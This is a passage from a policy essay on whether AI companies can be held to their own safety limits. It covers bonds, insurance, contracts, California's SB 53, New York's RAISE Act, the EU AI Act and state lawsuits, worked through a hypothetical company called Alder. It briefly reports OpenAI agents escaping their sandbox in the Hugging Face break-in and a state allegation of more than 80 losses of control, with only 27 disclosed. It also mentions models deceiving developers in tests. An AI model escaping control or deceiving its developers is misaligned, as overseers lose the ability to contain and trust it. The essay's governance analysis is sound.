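A company can weaken all these channels by changing its rules or its staff. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Closing a team leaves fewer people who would recognise the next breach, though it doesn't stop former members from speaking. Legal protection for whistleblowers is more durable because a company can't withdraw it.

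Employees won't always want a limit enforced, either. Many own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to quit to put pressure on the board.

### A bond that Alder would lose

Alder could raise the penalty directly by posting a bond, which is money it hands to someone else and loses if it breaks its promise. Construction firms often provide a similar guarantee that they will finish a building. No leading AI company appears to have posted a bond to back a safety limit.

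Alder already faces a penalty of $10 million. It would hire the team only if the total penalty were above $35 million, and stop only if it were above $85 million, so a bond would have to exceed $25 million for the first and $75 million for the second. Suppose locking up the money for a year costs Alder 5% of the bond in lost returns. As before, going ahead unready does $135 million of harm to outsiders.

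| Bond | Total penalty | What Alder does | Average cost to Alder | Average harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Doesn't hire; goes ahead if unready | 50% × 25 = 12.5 | 50% × 135 = 67.5 |
| 30 | 40 | Hires; goes ahead if unready and loses the bond | 20 + 10% × 55 + 1.5 = 27 | 10% × 135 = 13.5 |
| 80 | 90 | Hires; stops if unready | 20 + 10% × 100 + 4 = 34 | 0 |

The smaller bond provides most of the benefit because it gets Alder to prepare. But either bond leaves Alder worse off unless it gains something from being believed. It would need to gain at least 14.5 from posting the smaller one, perhaps from hospitals and banks that prefer a supplier with a limit they can trust. Without such customers, Alder will probably post no bond, or one too small to matter.

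Alder also has to choose carefully who would receive the money. Suppose it posts a bond of 80 and promises the money to a single charity. If Alder turns out to be unready, it prefers to stop, so the charity will get nothing. Alder could offer the charity 40 to cancel the bond. The charity would gain 40, and Alder would lose 65 in total instead of the 100 it would lose by stopping. Both would be better off, but outsiders would suffer the harm. Lenders have long faced the same problem, in which both parties want to change the contract when the time comes. A settlement would be much harder to arrange if the money were divided among fifty recipients who all had to agree to it.

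Even a bond that Alder expects to settle for 40 has some value. Being unready would cost Alder 65, and 40% of that is 26, which is more than the 20 it would pay for the team, so it would still hire them.

The bond has to refer to a fixed version of the limit, or Alder could raise its threshold from 60 to 70 and get its money back. An outsider has to judge whether Alder broke its promise. The bond also has to grow with competition. If a fast rival raised Alder's cost of stopping to 200, it would take a bond of more than 175 to make Alder stop, and the bond of 80 would only get it to prepare.

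To deter a real company, a bond would have to be enormous. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its share offering and a simultaneous private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A $1 billion bond, less than 1% of that, might be enough to get a safeguards team hired, but it is hard to imagine it stopping the release of a leading model.

### Insurance and contracts

Insurers already sell cover for some losses caused by AI, but ordinary insurance could weaken a limit. If an insurer paid for the 15 of harm that Alder bears, going ahead unready would cost Alder 10 instead of 25, and the safeguards team would be worth only 4 to it. A policy that lapsed whenever Alder broke its limit would avoid this. An insurer might also inspect Alder's safeguards before setting a price, which would improve detection and reward preparation a year early. Insurance works best if Alder must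 pay for harm to outsiders, because otherwise it has little reason to insure against most of the damage. Insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and none could pay for the worst ones.

Customers and investors could write a limit into their contracts. A hospital, for example, might reserve the right to cancel if Alder released a model without the promised tests. An investor could agree to provide money in stages and withhold the next payment after a breach, much as a bank gains power over a borrower that breaks a loan covenant. These rights would survive a rewrite of Alder's policy if the contract set out the limit in full.

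The leading AI companies haven't announced contracts of this kind, although some have influential investors. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the offering and still has an agreement to provide another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion. Either could in principle ask for a safety condition. But a supplier would be an odd choice to enforce a pause, because it earns more when Anthropic trains more. Large customers would be better placed to enforce one, unless they mostly wanted the newest model as soon as possible.

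### Can the company take it all apart again?

Whoever sets up one of these arrangements can often undo it. Anthropic can end METR's access, a board can change its internal rules, and Alder can decline to renew its bond. If staff expect this to happen as soon as a limit becomes expensive to keep, the arrangement adds little to the promise it was supposed to support.

One reply is that a company hurts itself by dismantling an arrangement in public. If Anthropic expelled METR the week before a launch, people would notice and probably assume the worst. In the example, if cancelling the bond lost Alder trust worth 40, Alder would be in the same position as if it had settled for 40. It would still cancel and go ahead, but it would have hired the team a year earlier. Alder would stop only if the loss from cancelling exceeded 75. So this reply is fairly convincing about preparation but much less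 so about stopping, particularly since Anthropic lost so little when it withdrew its promise to pause.

A company can also weaken an arrangement without cancelling it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November pilot programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from September. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access, and is glad OpenAI did this much voluntarily. But because Altman never had to announce that he was withdrawing the pledge, OpenAI avoided most of the embarrassment.

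A notice period would make quiet withdrawal harder. Alder could agree to give a year's warning before it cancels its bond or ends its evaluators' access. If it releases a new model every six months, the bond and access would still apply to the next one, and customers would have a year to ask why Alder was withdrawing. By contrast, OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after four months and six weeks respectively unless OpenAI agrees to continue.

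## Can the law hold a company to its own limits?

A company can't repeal a law the way it can end an evaluator's access or let a bond lapse. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI companies' safety policies at least partly binding but let the companies write most of the content.

### How a voluntary policy becomes a duty

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. If Alder's framework promises thirty days of attacks by outside experts and Alder allows only ten, it has broken the law.

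The law applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company's framework has to describe how it sets and tests its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the state doesn't choose the thresholds or the safeguards, and according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company can therefore comply by promising little in its framework, as long as it keeps those promises.

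A reasonable case for this design is that legislators would probably have put many thresholds in the wrong place, and a law is much slower to correct than a company's policy. The weakness is that the company still decides how much the law requires of it.

Some of the duties apply whatever a company has promised. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro might now be illegal. But the law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google could have argued that an experimental release qualified. Companies must also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

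The law also makes it safer for staff to report a breach. A company may not retaliate against employees who manage the risk of serious incidents for telling the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that it has broken SB 53. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

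### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nearly copies California's law, with the same size tests and the same duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules under the act, so New York could become stricter without passing another law.

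The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so. The code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), but a company that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

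| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, released or running in New York | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Following one's own policy | A legal duty | A legal duty | Part of the code for companies that sign it |
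| Revising the policy | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days | The same | Record the reasons and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, alongside a new office at the financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
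| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2026 for new models and 2027 for older ones |

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the two enforcement dates for Europe. Under those dates, companies had a duty during the first year, but nobody could yet penalise them for neglecting it.

### What happens if a company revises its policy first

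SB 53 allows a company to waive its own limit by revising it. If Alder's model scores 64 and Alder raises the threshold from 60 to 70 before the release, it breaks neither its policy nor the law, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

The timing is a little unclear. Alder might change the threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. But until then the public would still be reading the old framework, so Alder could be making a misleading statement about its compliance, which the law also forbids.

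SB 53 still prevents Alder from waiving its limit quietly, and a false justification could itself be a violation. Outsiders also get a dated explanation that they can compare with the test results. This makes a revision more embarrassing, but the law doesn't penalize a company for relaxing its limit if it openly says that its rivals are catching up.

The gap is smaller in Europe because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the act. Alder could rewrite its framework and still be in breach if its safeguards weren't good enough. Under the code, companies should also go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for that, so the strength of this limit depends largely on how willing the AI Office is to disagree.

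Making promises binding may also lead companies to promise less. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026. The law is unlikely to be the main reason, because Anthropic gave other reasons and OpenAI had loosened its framework before California passed the law. Still, a lawyer advising a company in 2026 would have had good reason to prefer a vague term like "acceptable" to a numerical limit.

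It can also matter which document is binding. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework is binding. Other companies could separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones more clearly.

### Fines and the cost of a delay

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

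In the Alder example, the company already faced a $10 million penalty for going ahead before it was ready. One maximum fine in California would raise that to $11 million, but the penalty would have to exceed $35 million for Alder to hire its safeguards team and $85 million for it to stop. California would have to win the maximum fine for 26 separate violations to get the team hired and for 76 to make Alder stop. In New York, where later violations carry larger fines, the state would need 10 and 26 violations.

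Real delays can cost far more than Alder's. Suppose a company sells $20 billion a year and its next model would raise sales by 20%. A six-week delay would cost it about $460 million in sales, or 460 times the maximum penalty for one violation in California. The original $10 million would have made little difference.

The maximum European fine for the same company is $600 million, more than the delay would cost. But the fine alone would make waiting cheaper only if the company thought it had at least a 77% chance of paying the full amount. Regulators seldom start with the maximum, so even the European fine may do more to encourage preparation than to stop a release.

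These sums don't include the business a company could lose after a court defeat. If a judge finds that it broke the law, it could lose government contracts and cautious customers, and a judge's finding is more believable than a watchdog's. This lost business may be the main way a case with a $1 million fine could hurt a very large company.

### The first alleged breach

The law's first public test came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute, described earlier, was over whether a High cybersecurity rating always required safeguards against a misaligned model.

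OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said its tests and its own experts had found that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have required the extra safeguards. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for working independently.

SB 53 provides a defence for a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but provides no such defence for failing to follow the framework. A sincere misreading of the framework might therefore excuse what OpenAI said about its compliance without excusing the release. Even so, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant, and a company that drafts its rules loosely has more room to argue that it followed them.

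The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, California doesn't appear to have brought a case over the release, so the allegation remains plausible but unproven. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it.

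OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and was applying the rating as a precaution. If it had decided instead that the model fell short of High, there would have been no extra safeguards to argue about. This should worry supporters of the law, because a binding framework gives companies another reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Karnofsky had the same worry about promises to pause.

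### California's case against OpenAI

Nine months after that release, California did sue OpenAI, over the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 had been little help with the incident itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic harm. They can also have to report a model that deceives its developer, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

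California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the company and its nonprofit parent. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older, broader laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

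Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, when it had removed safeguards, ignored warning signs and not followed its own policies. He also alleges that the company obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

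OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on any of the claims.

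The claim about misleading the public depends on what OpenAI said, so a company could avoid a similar claim in future by saying less. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had deleted every promise from its policy the week before, because that claim is based on OpenAI's conduct. This would close much of the gap in SB 53.

The money at stake is hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, but if it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes.

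An injunction may matter more than a fine, because Alder can treat a fine as a cost of launching, but a judge can punish its executives for contempt if they ignore an injunction. Courts are slow, though. California filed its case four months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had released a more capable model.

### Misleading customers and investors

Other officials are using similar laws. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Florida had already sued, accusing the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state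 cases from October. These mostly concern what ChatGPT does to its users, so they will show how judges treat a company's general safety claims, but they won't settle whether it has to keep to a threshold.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. On 12 November, four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law instead. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That is an ambitious request, and private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

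The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's share filing that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Such a warning helps protect Anthropic if shareholders later say it hid the danger, but it also gives other plaintiffs the company's own description of that danger.

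Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contained a false or misleading statement about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. So a listed company risks being sued if it claims in such a filing to follow a safety limit that it doesn't follow.

But these laws protect investors, who may not mind a broken limit. Investors can recover money only if they lost some, usually because the share price fell. If Alder secretly skipped its thirty days of attacks and the early launch raised its profits, its shareholders would have little to complain about. They would have a case only if an accident or a scandal later cost them money, and by then the limit would already have failed.

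### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

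The developer first brings safety up to a level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. With an equal split and some simple numbers put into the paper's equations, they earn

developer: 2β₁ − β₀²

specialist: 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Each extra unit of safety earns each company 2, but each addition costs the company making it more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the final level is 2.

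| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 for the developer, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.6, which is below the 2 it had already reached. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.6 by itself if necessary, so it adds nothing, saves its costs and earns slightly more. The specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum.

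High enough standards for both companies have the opposite effect. Without them, each company ignores the half of the revenue that goes to the other, so it adds too little safety. Both would earn more if they both added more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. A law that binds both commits them to the higher level, and each company's profit rises from 3 to 4.

The first result is more a warning against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use general-purpose models than a forecast for California, because SB 53 applies to the models' developers. The second result doesn't support SB 53, because it depends on a minimum that the regulator sets and strictly enforces, and SB 53 has no minimum. Laufer and colleagues also leave out harm to outsiders and assume that safety attracts customers, which is less true of safeguards that customers never see.

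The commitment result helps explain why a company might ask for stricter rules. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for signs that they could break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring, and a law would make its rivals pay too. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suspected that the change would also hold back smaller competitors, and both could easily be true.

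### Is the law itself a soft limit?

Companies have some reason to expect that a law will change before it binds them, just as their staff may expect a company policy to change. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in 2027, drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million.

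In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. It had a fair reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The proposal kept the main duties for general-purpose models, but their developers had now seen that the act's deadlines could be postponed.

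The federal government is a bigger threat to the American state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and by its own terms SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. When Congress considered overriding state AI laws in late 2025, 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

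A comprehensive federal bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A federal law could be much better than SB 53, particularly if it set minimum safeguards that no company could revise. But companies have a reason to wait while nobody knows whether the bill will pass or what it will contain.

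Doubts of this kind compound. Suppose a law would let a court stop Alder from going ahead before it is ready. Alder's managers think there is a 60% chance that the law will still exist when their model reaches the threshold, and a 50% chance that the state would then act in time. Either doubt alone would leave them with enough reason to hire the safeguards team. Together they reduce the chance of enforcement to 30%, just below the one-in-three chance needed to justify hiring the team.

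Even so, a law is harder to abandon than a company's policy. Repealing SB 53 would take a public vote by people who don't own the models. The law stayed in force throughout 2026 despite the executive order, while Anthropic, Google and xAI all revised their policies that year.

### Has any government blocked a model?

No government appears to have blocked or withdrawn a frontier model in 2026 because its developer had crossed a safety threshold. The nearest examples concern a different kind of harm. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok under their powers over online content, after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks.

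In Europe, the Commission can go further and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In California, the attorney general has to persuade a judge. New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a company can file one whether or not its model is safe.

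Waymo needs permission from California's motor vehicle department to operate its driverless cars in the state, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department. In November 2026, the department ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, reports that Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets too, although nobody had ordered it to. American AI companies, by contrast, don't need anyone's permission to train or release a model.
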